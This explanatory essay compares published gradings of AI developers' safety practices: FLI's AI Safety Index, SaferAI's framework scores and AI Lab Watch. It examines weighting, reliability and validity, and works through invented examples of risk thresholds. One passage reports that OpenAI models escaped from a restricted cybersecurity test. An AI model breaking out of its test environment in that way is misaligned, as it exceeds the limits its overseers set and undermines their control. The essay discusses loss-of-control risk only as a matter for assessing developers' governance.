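# Grading AI developers' safety practices: why a common scale is hard to build, and how outside indices compare with government standards

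## What is graded, who grades it, and what a common scale would need

A handful of organisations publish grades of AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They grade how each developer looks for severe risks in its models and what it does to reduce them. Severe risks are those of large-scale harm, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical systems, or a model that its operators can no longer control. The best-known grading is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, a panel of seven experts graded nine developers. Anthropic came first, and no developer got more than a C+. xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France failed.

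The panel's overall grade is an average over six domains, including the company's published policies, its tests, its record on harms so far and its protection for whistleblowers. A developer can do well in one domain and badly in another, so a C+ is not a simple measure of how dangerous its models are. Anyone who wants to compare two bodies' grades, or build one scale for all of them, has to start with what each body assessed.

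### Promises, findings and safeguards

A safety framework is a published set of promises about how a developer will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks that developers had published by then. They describe an if-then rule as the core of a good framework. The developer names a level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, and the protection it must have in place once a model reaches that level. If the protection is not ready, the developer stops developing or releasing the model until it is. The threshold should follow from a risk tolerance, which is the greatest risk the developer will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity of harm. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance.

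A risk assessment covers one particular model. The developer or an outside tester checks whether the model can, for example, break into a well-defended network or guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the usual practice in risk management and separates analysis, which estimates how likely and how bad a harm is, from evaluation, which decides whether that is acceptable. The quality of the analysis depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability before they measure it, because too little effort can make the model look safer than it is.

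Safeguards are the measures a developer takes to make harm less likely or less severe. They include training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring users, and securing the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run it). The natural way to grade a safeguard is to attack it, and here too the result depends on how hard the tester tries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, describes a benchmark called AILuminate on which several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" safety ratings in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse under prompts designed to defeat its defences.

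A developer's documents, assessments and safeguards can earn very different grades, as the invented developer Norvane shows. Norvane publishes a forty-page framework with numerical thresholds for biological and cyber risks, a promise to pause if it cannot meet them, and a board committee with a veto. Someone who grades documents gives it 80 out of 100. Norvane then tests its newest model for only four days before release. The testers give the model no tools and make little attempt to get better answers from it, and Norvane reports in the system card that the model stays below every threshold. Someone who grades assessments gives this 30, because the model might well cross a threshold under a serious test. Since Norvane believes the model is below the thresholds, it can release the model without extra protection and break none of its promises. Outsiders get past the filters in an afternoon,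 so someone who grades safeguards gives them 20.

A developer can also have strong filters and careful testers but publish only two vague pages about them. Stelling and colleagues concede that their method would underrate such a company and overrate one that writes detailed commitments and ignores them. As an example of poor follow-through, they cite xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card.

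The July 2026 index grades these things in separate domains. Its Risk Assessment domain covers tests that developers have carried out, not tests they have promised. Another domain covers published frameworks, and a third, Current Harms, covers benchmark results, incidents and the robustness of safeguards. A developer's grades can differ widely between domains. Alibaba Cloud, which has no published framework, got an F for risk assessment and a C- for current harms. The overall grade does not show these differences.

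### Indices, standards, laws and audits

These gradings are indices, meaning that a body with no legal power over developers scores several of them and publishes the results. A bad score harms only a developer's reputation. This is intentional, since the Future of Life Institute describes its purpose as creating "reputational pressure to meet higher standards." An index has to rely mostly on what developers choose to publish. The institute also sends developers a questionnaire, which five of the nine returned in 2026, and acknowledges that it has to assume official company reports are truthful.

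A technical standard is a specification, usually written by a committee of experts at a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A company either conforms to it or does not, so there are no grades. ISO 14971, for instance, covers risk management for medical devices. AI has standards too, such as ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that these mainly address narrow AI (systems for a limited task) and largely predate general-purpose models. A developer could conform to them and still do little about the risks that concern the index panels.

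Laws differ from both in that a public authority can punish a breach. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is an in-between case, because signing is voluntary but a developer that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is mandatory. Three bills on frontier AI were under consideration in Washington in early December 2026. Each would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

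An audit is an outside party's examination of a developer with access to evidence that the public does not have. Of the four, only an audit could settle whether Norvane's testers really had four days. But an audit may be unreliable if the developer picks an auditor with too little expertise or independence, and a grader who reads only the framework, as Stelling and colleagues did, would still give the developer credit for promising one.

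In practice the categories depend on one another. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for frameworks (the individual items on which an index scores a developer) from SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and her co-authors worked. It also gave its panel a summary of the Code of Practice and SB 53 as background. SB 53 measures a developer against the developer's own framework. This creates a conflict, because graders of documents reward specific commitments, but under a law of this kind those are the commitments a developer can most easily be fined for breaking.

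The main events so far, in order:

- July 2023: Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- October 2023: Stanford researchers published the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what developers disclose.
- May 2024: At the AI Seoul Summit, developers promised to publish safety frameworks.
- November 2024: The Future of Life Institute published its first index, with six companies; SaferAI's first ratings came out the same year.
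- July 2025: The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appeared.
- September 2025: California enacted SB 53.
- August 2026: The European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.
- September 2026: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body of their own, without government oversight, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.
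- December 2026: Developers in a nonbinding accord with the White House accepted an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, a step covered in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

### Validity, reliability and weighting

Psychologists and education researchers, who have studied the meaning of scores for decades, call a score valid to the extent that evidence supports the way people interpret it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing job candidates, stresses that validity therefore belongs to the interpretation and not to the test. Norvane's 80 may be valid as a measure of a document's quality, but it is not valid as a measure of how safe Norvane's models are.

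The same paper takes two main threats to validity from the psychologist Samuel Messick, and both affect the grading of developers. The first is that a test can leave out part of what it is supposed to measure. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it. The second is that scores can depend on something the test is not supposed to measure. An index based on public documents will tend to favour companies that publish a lot and write well, whether or not they are safer. SaferAI later scored only frameworks, partly because developers differ greatly in how much other material they publish.

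One way to check validity is to see whether different measures of the same thing agree, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists as convergent validity. Scores for AI developers agree only in part. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%, whereas AI Lab Watch, an independent tracker, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues say the gap arises because they scored explicit commitments, while AI Lab Watch counted many other things, including research output. That seems right, and it also means that neither score can be treated as a measure of "safety" without further argument.

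*SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating AI systems, divides reliability into consistency over time, across versions of the same evaluation and among its component parts, plus agreement between raters when people do the rating. Agreement between raters matters most here, because nearly all these grades depend on someone's reading of ambiguous text. On SaferAI's scale, a framework earns 25% for "partially" addressing a criterion and 50% for "moderately" addressing it, and reasonable people will disagree about which applies. SaferAI's researchers reviewed each other's scores and revised them until few disagreements remained. This makes the published scores consistent, but it does not show how much two graders working alone would have differed. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so an outsider could grade the same frameworks independently and compare the results. The Future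 of Life Institute averages its reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so an outsider cannot compare grades with any single reviewer.

High reliability is worth little on its own. Any two people who count the pages of a framework will get the same number.

Most overall scores are weighted averages, in which each part's score counts for a set share of the total. Choosing those shares, or weights, is a judgement about what matters, and it can change the ranking. SaferAI gives equal weight to four parts, which are risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (roughly, safeguards) and governance. Meta's scores on them are 23, 27, 20 and 15, and Google DeepMind's are 22, 21, 27 and 12. With equal weights Meta is just ahead, but if risk treatment counts double, Google DeepMind leads by about 22 to 21. The Future of Life Institute's panel has no fixed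 weights within a domain, so each reviewer decides which indicators matter most. A common scale would need weights that its users have agreed on, or at least published scores for each part so that readers can apply their own.

The last design choice is whether to grade companies against a fixed standard or against each other. Both indices discussed here use fixed standards. SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which is a large part of why its top score was only 34%. For comparison, it calculated that a developer matching the best existing practice on every criterion would get 54%. Grading on a curve would be simpler and would avoid the question of how safe is safe enough, which is hard to settle without a stable scientific consensus. But a curve cannot show a general decline, because if the top four companies all slip by the same amount, their ranks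 stay the same. The July 2026 panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger points.

### Grading practices in place of outcomes

Grading would be much easier if graders could check their scores against results, but the harms of most concern are very rare or have not happened yet. Aviation safety improved in large part because investigators worked out why accidents happened and everyone could see which practices prevented the next one. Stelling and colleagues argue that frontier AI may not allow this kind of learning, because some possible harms are irreversible or global and a developer would get no second attempt.

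A clean record is only weak evidence that a developer is safe. A developer with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, which would be an appalling level of risk, would still have a 73% chance of going three years without one ($0.9^3 \approx 0.73$). A developer a thousand times safer would almost certainly go three years without one too, so in most cases their records would not distinguish them.

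Smaller harms are more common, and people count them with mixed success. Stanford HAI reports 362 incidents for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, up from 233 the year before. Human editors check each entry, and coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that searches the news automatically, and it found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. Neither count adjusts for how many people use a company's products, and it is unclear whether a company that handles everyday incidents well would also prevent a catastrophe.

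So graders score practices: whether a developer has thresholds, tests against them, lets outsiders check, and gives someone the authority to stop a release. The belief that these practices reduce the risk of catastrophe comes mostly from other industries, where accidents have tested it. It is sensible, but for frontier AI it is still an assumption. Stelling and colleagues state that assumption when they suggest that better frameworks could substantially improve safety, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction."

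## Grades given by expert panels

When nobody can check practices against outcomes, one option is to show the evidence to experts and average their opinions. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does this in its AI Safety Index, and has published four editions since November 2024. The latest edition, from Summer 2026, covers nine developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

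### From evidence to grade

FLI chose the companies mainly from the rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models, on 11 April 2026. It also wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which is presumably why Mistral was included for the first time. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but FLI kept it for one more edition.

FLI's staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Most of it was public: system cards, research papers, company policies, interviews with executives, benchmark results and press reports. To fill the gaps, the staff emailed each company a 35-question survey, with nearly half the questions about whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai responded. On 3 June the staff stopped collecting evidence and sent the seven reviewers the survey answers and about 85 pages of grading sheets.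 The sheets also explain the relevant Chinese rules, because Chinese companies often rely on regulation where American companies write voluntary policies.

A reviewer does not grade single indicators. For each company, the reviewer gives one letter for a whole domain, using a written scale of absolute standards, and decides how much each indicator in the domain should count. FLI assigns domains by expertise, so not every reviewer grades every domain. It converts the letters into grade points on the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0 and an F zero, with steps of 0.3 or 0.4 for pluses and minuses. Then it averages twice, first over the reviewers in each domain and then over the six domains:

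$$S = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\left(\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{r=1}^{n_d} g_{rd}\right)$$

Here $g_{rd}$ is the grade that reviewer $r$ gave the company in domain $d$, and $n_d$ is the number of reviewers who graded that domain.

The second average gives every domain the same weight, however many indicators it has. Governance and Accountability has four, and three of them concern whistleblowing. A reviewer who weighs all indicators in a domain equally therefore makes whistleblowing worth 12.5% of the overall score ($\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{6}$). Tests for dangerous capabilities are one of six indicators in Risk Assessment, so they would be worth 2.8%, and I doubt anyone would choose those weights deliberately.

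The formula also gives a reviewer more influence in a domain that few others grade. Each reviewer's grade makes up 1/18 of the company's overall score if three reviewers grade the domain, and 1/42 if seven do. In the Winter 2025 edition, FLI required at least three grades before averaging a domain. Its description of the 2026 method does not mention a minimum.

### Results by domain

The overall scores and domain grades for Summer 2026 were:

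| Developer | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
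| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

In Risk Assessment, the three leaders all got a C+. FLI ranks OpenAI first because of the breadth of its tests and its work with outside testers, but its lead is too small to show in the letter grades. None of the nine developers had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people do harm. Almost none had an independent review of its tests.

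Current Harms now covers military use as well as benchmarks and incidents. xAI failed after reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of minors on a large scale. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai did better than Meta in this category, although Meta finished well ahead of both overall. One reviewer cited a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety.

Because reviewers are free to choose weights, a company can lose marks for something its competitors also do, as the military indicator shows. According to FLI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral seek defence work. But the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, whose limits on domestic surveillance they also praised.

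The panel grades Safety Frameworks on SaferAI's criteria. Five of the nine developers have published a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not, but each got a D-, just one step below xAI, which has published one. The reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud some credit for signing safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams.

Existential Safety covers preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities and might escape control. Six of the nine developers failed. The reviewers found no explicit strategy even at the top three, which scored higher mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer argued against relying on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, because "detection is not prevention." Researchers still debate this, and a reviewer with a higher opinion of interpretability could reasonably have given Anthropic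 more credit.

The standard in this domain can be so high that an F is no surprise. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), FLI's press release for the Winter 2025 edition, quotes one reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He wants proof that developers can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, the level he gives for nuclear reactors. Instead, he says, they admit that the risk could be one in ten or even one in three.

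Anthropic received the highest grade in Governance and Accountability, a B. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company. Grades were highest in the Information Sharing domain, where Anthropic led with a B+. Anthropic was the only developer to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message) and a specification of how its models should behave.

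### Recalculating the scores

Readers can roughly check an overall score by averaging the domain letters. Anthropic's six letters convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, while FLI reports 2.66. The two differ because FLI averages the unrounded domain scores, and each letter covers a range of scores. For example, 2.70 and 2.95 both appear as a B-.

FLI gives a company a letter grade only if its score reaches that letter's full value. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C because a C+ starts at 2.3, and xAI's 0.65 is an F because a D- starts at 0.7. If FLI rounded to the nearest letter, all three companies would move up a grade. FLI's own text calls OpenAI's 2.28 a C+ in one place, which is inconsistent with this rule.

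In the Winter 2025 edition, OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+. Its score then fell by 0.03, which lowered its grade to a C. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C.

One reviewer could cause a change of that size. If five reviewers grade a domain and one lowers the grade from a B to a C, the company's overall score drops by 1/30, or about 0.03. Two reviewers also left the panel between editions, and one joined. So OpenAI's lower letter grade is not good evidence that anything at OpenAI got worse. Its domain grades are more informative, because they show that Risk Assessment fell from a B to a C+ while Current Harms improved from a C- to a C.

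The headline result, that no developer beat a C+, depends on the existential safety domain. Without that domain, Anthropic's letter grades average 2.8, a B-. Its reported overall score of 2.66 allows a closer estimate. The six domain scores add up to 15.96, and Anthropic's D+ in existential safety means a score of at least 1.3 and less than 1.7, so the other five domains must average between about 2.85 and 2.93. The same calculation puts OpenAI between 2.40 and 2.48, a C+. The top four developers stay in the same order.

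The ranking of the top developers is therefore more robust than their letter grades. Whether existential safety belongs in the average depends on what the reader wants to know. FLI includes it because it considers planning for existential risks urgent, and notes that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address the subject. A reader who thinks loss of control is the main danger might want existential safety to count for far more than a sixth of the grade, while someone choosing a chatbot for a customer service desk might leave it out.

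Readers do confuse what the grades measure. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, covered the Winter 2025 results under a headline about "an existential safety index", although existential safety was only one of six domains. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) was more careful, telling business customers that the grades do not certify how a model will behave in their own systems and are more useful for judging a supplier's governance than for ranking products.

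### Comparing one edition with the next

FLI keeps most of its indicators from one edition to the next so that readers can follow a company over time. All 35 indicators of the Winter 2025 edition survived into Summer 2026, with two additions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gives a third set of scores on the same scale:

| Developer | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
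|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 |

Anthropic's score has barely moved, though all six of its domain grades changed between the last two editions, four of them for the better. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half. It seems unlikely that its practices changed that much. The Winter 2025 edition was the first to include an explanation of Chinese regulation, and FLI reports that reviewers commended several practices that Chinese law requires. Two new reviewers, Sharon Li and Yi Zeng, also joined the panel that winter. These changes may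 account for part of the rise, but FLI kept them in 2026, so they cannot explain the fall.

Stable indicators also help less when reviewers can look beyond them. Cumming says that grades for current harms fell in Winter 2025 "in no small part" because of incidents involving ChatGPT. OpenAI's grade in that domain fell from a B to a C- in one edition. The domain had no indicator for incidents in that edition, only benchmarks and items on fine-tuning, watermarks and privacy, so the drop partly reflects what the reviewers chose to consider. They were arguably right to take the incidents seriously, and FLI added an indicator for them in the next edition.

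The grades also go out of date quickly. The Summer 2026 edition covers evidence only up to 3 June, and by August eWeek was reporting that OpenAI models had escaped from a restricted cybersecurity test. OpenAI keeps its first place in Risk Assessment until the next edition.

### Disclosure and the survey

FLI concedes that it has trouble telling poor disclosure from poor practice because companies decide what to publish. The survey results suggest this problem may be serious. In Winter 2025, five of the eight companies answered the survey, and they took the top five places. The five companies that answered in Summer 2026 also took the top five.

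Two companies changed whether they answered. Meta had not answered in the winter but did in 2026, and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh.

Answering the survey may raise a company's grades by giving reviewers something to credit, especially on whistleblowing and internal practices that outsiders rarely see. Companies with better practices may also be more willing to describe them. Both explanations are probably true, and the published grades are not enough to separate them. Answering does not guarantee a good grade, since Z.ai answered both times and its governance grade still fell from a D to an F. The Grok scandal, which was unrelated to the survey, also counted against xAI.

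FLI could learn more by asking its reviewers to grade each company twice, once from public evidence alone and once with the survey answers. The difference would be a rough measure of how much answering the survey affects a company's grade.

The reviewers had little evidence about the lowest-graded companies and disagreed about how to treat what was missing. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that there were no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers. All three got an F, so the missing evidence counted against them. I think that is defensible in a grading meant to push companies towards disclosure, but such an F does not show that a company behaved badly.

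That exchange is one of the few visible signs of how much the reviewers differ. Individual grades are confidential, and the average doesn't show how widely they vary. Two Cs average 2.0, and so do an A and an F. Confidentiality may protect reviewers from pressure by the companies they grade, but FLI could publish the number of grades and their spread for each domain without naming anyone. Readers could then judge whether a difference of 0.2 between two companies is meaningful.

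Mistral made a different complaint to Axios, saying that FLI's approach penalises developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral's business customers decide how to adapt a model and which safety controls to build around it. The company also argues that open models allow independent scrutiny.

The complaint is partly fair for one indicator, protection against fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards, because a developer has little control over what people do with weights it has given away. In the Winter 2025 edition, FLI also advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights, so openness can count against a company. But most of Mistral's Fs have little to do with open weights. A developer of open models can still publish a safety framework and test for dangerous capabilities before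 release.

### The views of FLI and its reviewers

FLI also campaigns for AI regulation. Its president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, is quoted in Cumming complaining that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants" and lobby against binding safety standards. In February 2026 FLI launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal rules on AI safety.

Some of this also appears in the indicators. One of the ten indicators in Information Sharing is whether a company answered FLI's survey. Another is whether it endorsed FLI's October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A third concerns the company's stance on AI safety laws.

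Answering a survey is at least a form of information sharing, but endorsing a ban is a policy position that a company could reject even if it shared everything it knows about its models. FLI justifies the indicator as a way to track participation in important voluntary commitments, and it groups the statement with the EU's Code of Practice and the promises made at the Seoul summit. Those commitments came out of government-run processes, however, while the statement came from FLI, which also does the scoring.

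The effect on the overall scores is probably small. If a reviewer weighs all ten indicators equally, the survey and the statement together make up 1/30 of a company's total, or at most 0.14 grade points. That would have been more than enough to give OpenAI its C+, but far too little to raise Mistral's F. Agreeing with FLI does not guarantee a good grade. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement, and the company still got a D for Information Sharing in 2026. FLI could easily end the argument by listing the item without scoring it.

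The choice of reviewers matters more. Axios points out that several of them are prominent researchers and advocates who share serious concerns about advanced AI. Russell has warned about loss of control for years, and Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. FLI defends its choice by saying that it picked the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, that they are volunteers, and that they, not FLI, decide the grades. FLI also publishes the evidence they saw.

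This answers the charge that FLI fixes the results, and anyone who finds a grade unfair can look up the facts behind it. The worry about shared views remains, because a reviewer can be independent of both FLI and the companies and still agree with FLI about how dangerous AI is. A panel of such reviewers would tend to grade every developer strictly, which would lower all the grades but leave the order mostly intact. The ranking is therefore easier to trust than the claim that even the best developer deserves only a C+. However, reviewers less worried about extinction might also have given more weight to present harms, which could change the order.

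Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and he took their growing participation as a sign that they care. But participation earns credit in the index, so a company that cares only about its grade also has a reason to take part. The share of companies that answered the survey fell slightly between the last two editions, from five of eight to five of nine.

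### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that ran from 2024 until September 2025, had a single grader. Its founder, Zach Stein-Perlman, is a researcher who worries that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* he described the project as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me." He listed actions that developers could take to make AI safer and scored each company on how fully it had carried them out.

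Stein-Perlman (2025), in the version online in July 2025, gives seven companies a percentage in each category. For sharing information about risks, Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13%. For planning, which means preparing for the case that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety turns out to be hard, Google DeepMind led with 26%, Anthropic got 14% and OpenAI got zero. A few months later, FLI's panel gave all three a D for existential safety. The two categories overlap only in part, since FLI's also covers safety research, but a reader comparing how well the companies plan would learn more from Stein-Perlman.

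In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that introduced the redesigned site, Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. Readers asked why the site then had so many numbers, and one asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers contained real information and were much better than nothing. A designer of the site added that they helped readers find where companies differ most.

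I find the designer's defence more convincing. A percentage is useful if it directs a reader to the right paragraph, even if nobody can say exactly what 37% means. It becomes a problem when someone copies it into a ranking without the paragraph. The same is true of FLI's letter grades, which come with written reasons that few news reports have room to include.

A single grader applies the same judgement to every company, and readers know whose judgement it is. A panel should be more accurate because individual errors partly cancel out, but the gain depends on how similar the reviewers are. If seven reviewers err independently, their average has a typical error about 38% as large as one reviewer's ($1/\sqrt{7}$). But their errors may be correlated, because they read the same grading sheets and share many assumptions. The true correlation is unknown, but if it were 0.5, the typical error would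 be about 76% as large as one reviewer's, and the panel of seven would be less accurate than two independent graders.

A panel backed by an institution lasts longer. Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025, while FLI, which has more than 35 full-time staff, has published two editions of its scorecard since. FLI still uses his list of the companies' safety research as evidence for its existential safety domain, and its staff add newer papers and the companies he did not cover. So when the two scorecards agree about a company's research, it is partly because both use his list.

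## Scoring safety frameworks as documents

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades much less material than FLI or AI Lab Watch. Its researchers score only each developer's safety framework, using 65 criteria. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered the first results when they came out in July 2025. Stelling and colleagues later published the full method and rescored developers that had changed their frameworks. Each of the 780 scores, one per developer per criterion, comes with the scorer's reasoning, quotations from the framework and a suggestion for improvement. The commentary runs to over 100,000 words, while the frameworks total little more than 100 pages.

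All twelve developers had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework. Six others that made the same promise, including Mistral and Z.ai, had not published one and so have no score. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, a conflict of interest that the study discloses.

### From a risk tolerance to a safeguard

SaferAI's idea of a good framework comes from an earlier proposal by its own Siméon Campos and colleagues, who borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and finance. They want both parts of an if-then rule to be measurable. If a key risk indicator, a sign of how dangerous a model is, reaches a set value, then a key control indicator, a sign of how well the safeguards work, must reach its own set value. Developers track these indicators themselves, separately from the ones an index uses to score them. The developer should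 also explain why this pair of values keeps the remaining risk below its tolerance. That explanation requires a risk model, which sets out step by step how its AI could lead to harm and how likely each step is.

Suppose that Norvane, the invented developer, will accept at most a 1% chance per year that its model enables a cyberattack costing more than $500 million. It expects 200 serious attempts a year. It estimates that once a model can solve 40% of the problems on a professional hacking test, an attacker with free use of the model would succeed once in 1,000 tries. If the safeguards let through a share $q$ of the attempts, the chance of at least one success in a year is

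$$P = 1-(1-0.001q)^{200}$$

Without safeguards ($q=1$), this is about 18%. To bring it down to 1%, Norvane must block about 95% of attempts ($q=0.05$). It then adds a safety margin to both numbers, because testers may miss some of the model's abilities and safeguards may work less well in use than in tests. Under the final rule, if a model solves 30% of the problems, the safeguards must stop at least 98% of the attacks that outside testers try. Until they do, Norvane does not release the model.

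An outsider could check every part of this rule and see that its weak point is the number of attempts, which nobody knows. If there are 2,000 a year rather than 200, blocking 98% of them leaves a yearly risk of about 4%, four times what Norvane said it would accept.

None of the twelve frameworks contains a complete rule of this kind. No developer states a tolerance that combines the severity of a harm with its probability. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their risk thresholds. None scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak success rate below 1% (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards). Google DeepMind scored highest for justifying a pair of thresholds, at 50%, because it explained why models with certain abilities need a certain level of protection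 against theft.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* also found that developers lack clear methods for defining acceptable risk and for linking a model's abilities to it. The groups behind the report and SaferAI's study overlap somewhat, since Malcolm Murray, the study's corresponding author, is also an author of the 2026 report.

### The scores

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
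|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
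| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The study's discussion and conclusion give an overall score of 51% for a hypothetical developer that combines the best practice on every criterion. This appears to be an error. The four parts average 51% only if risk analysis is scored at 28%, which is OpenAI's own score for that part, not the highest score possible from combining different developers' practices.

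A developer's scores can vary widely within one framework. xAI describes in five steps how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, and Stelling and colleagues consider this the best published risk model in any framework. But xAI writes only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards" to protect its models from theft. It scored zero for that protection and 5% for risk treatment as a whole.

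Nearly all the frameworks share some gaps. Eight developers scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and the other four got 10%. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

The gap between the median and the best practice is widest in governance, at 55 percentage points, because different companies do different things well. Microsoft makes named senior executives responsible for risks, G42 has a management committee for them, and OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by the company's leadership. Anthropic lets staff report breaches anonymously. A developer could copy all of these practices without any new science, yet the median score for having an executive risk officer is zero.

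The gap is smallest in risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers have failed to adopt good governance practices that already exist, whereas good methods of risk analysis may not exist yet. They used the 28% figure, which puts the gap in risk analysis at only 11 points. With the correct figure of 39%, the gap is 22 points, so their argument is weaker and developers could learn a fair amount from each other in risk analysis too.

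### How judgement enters the scores

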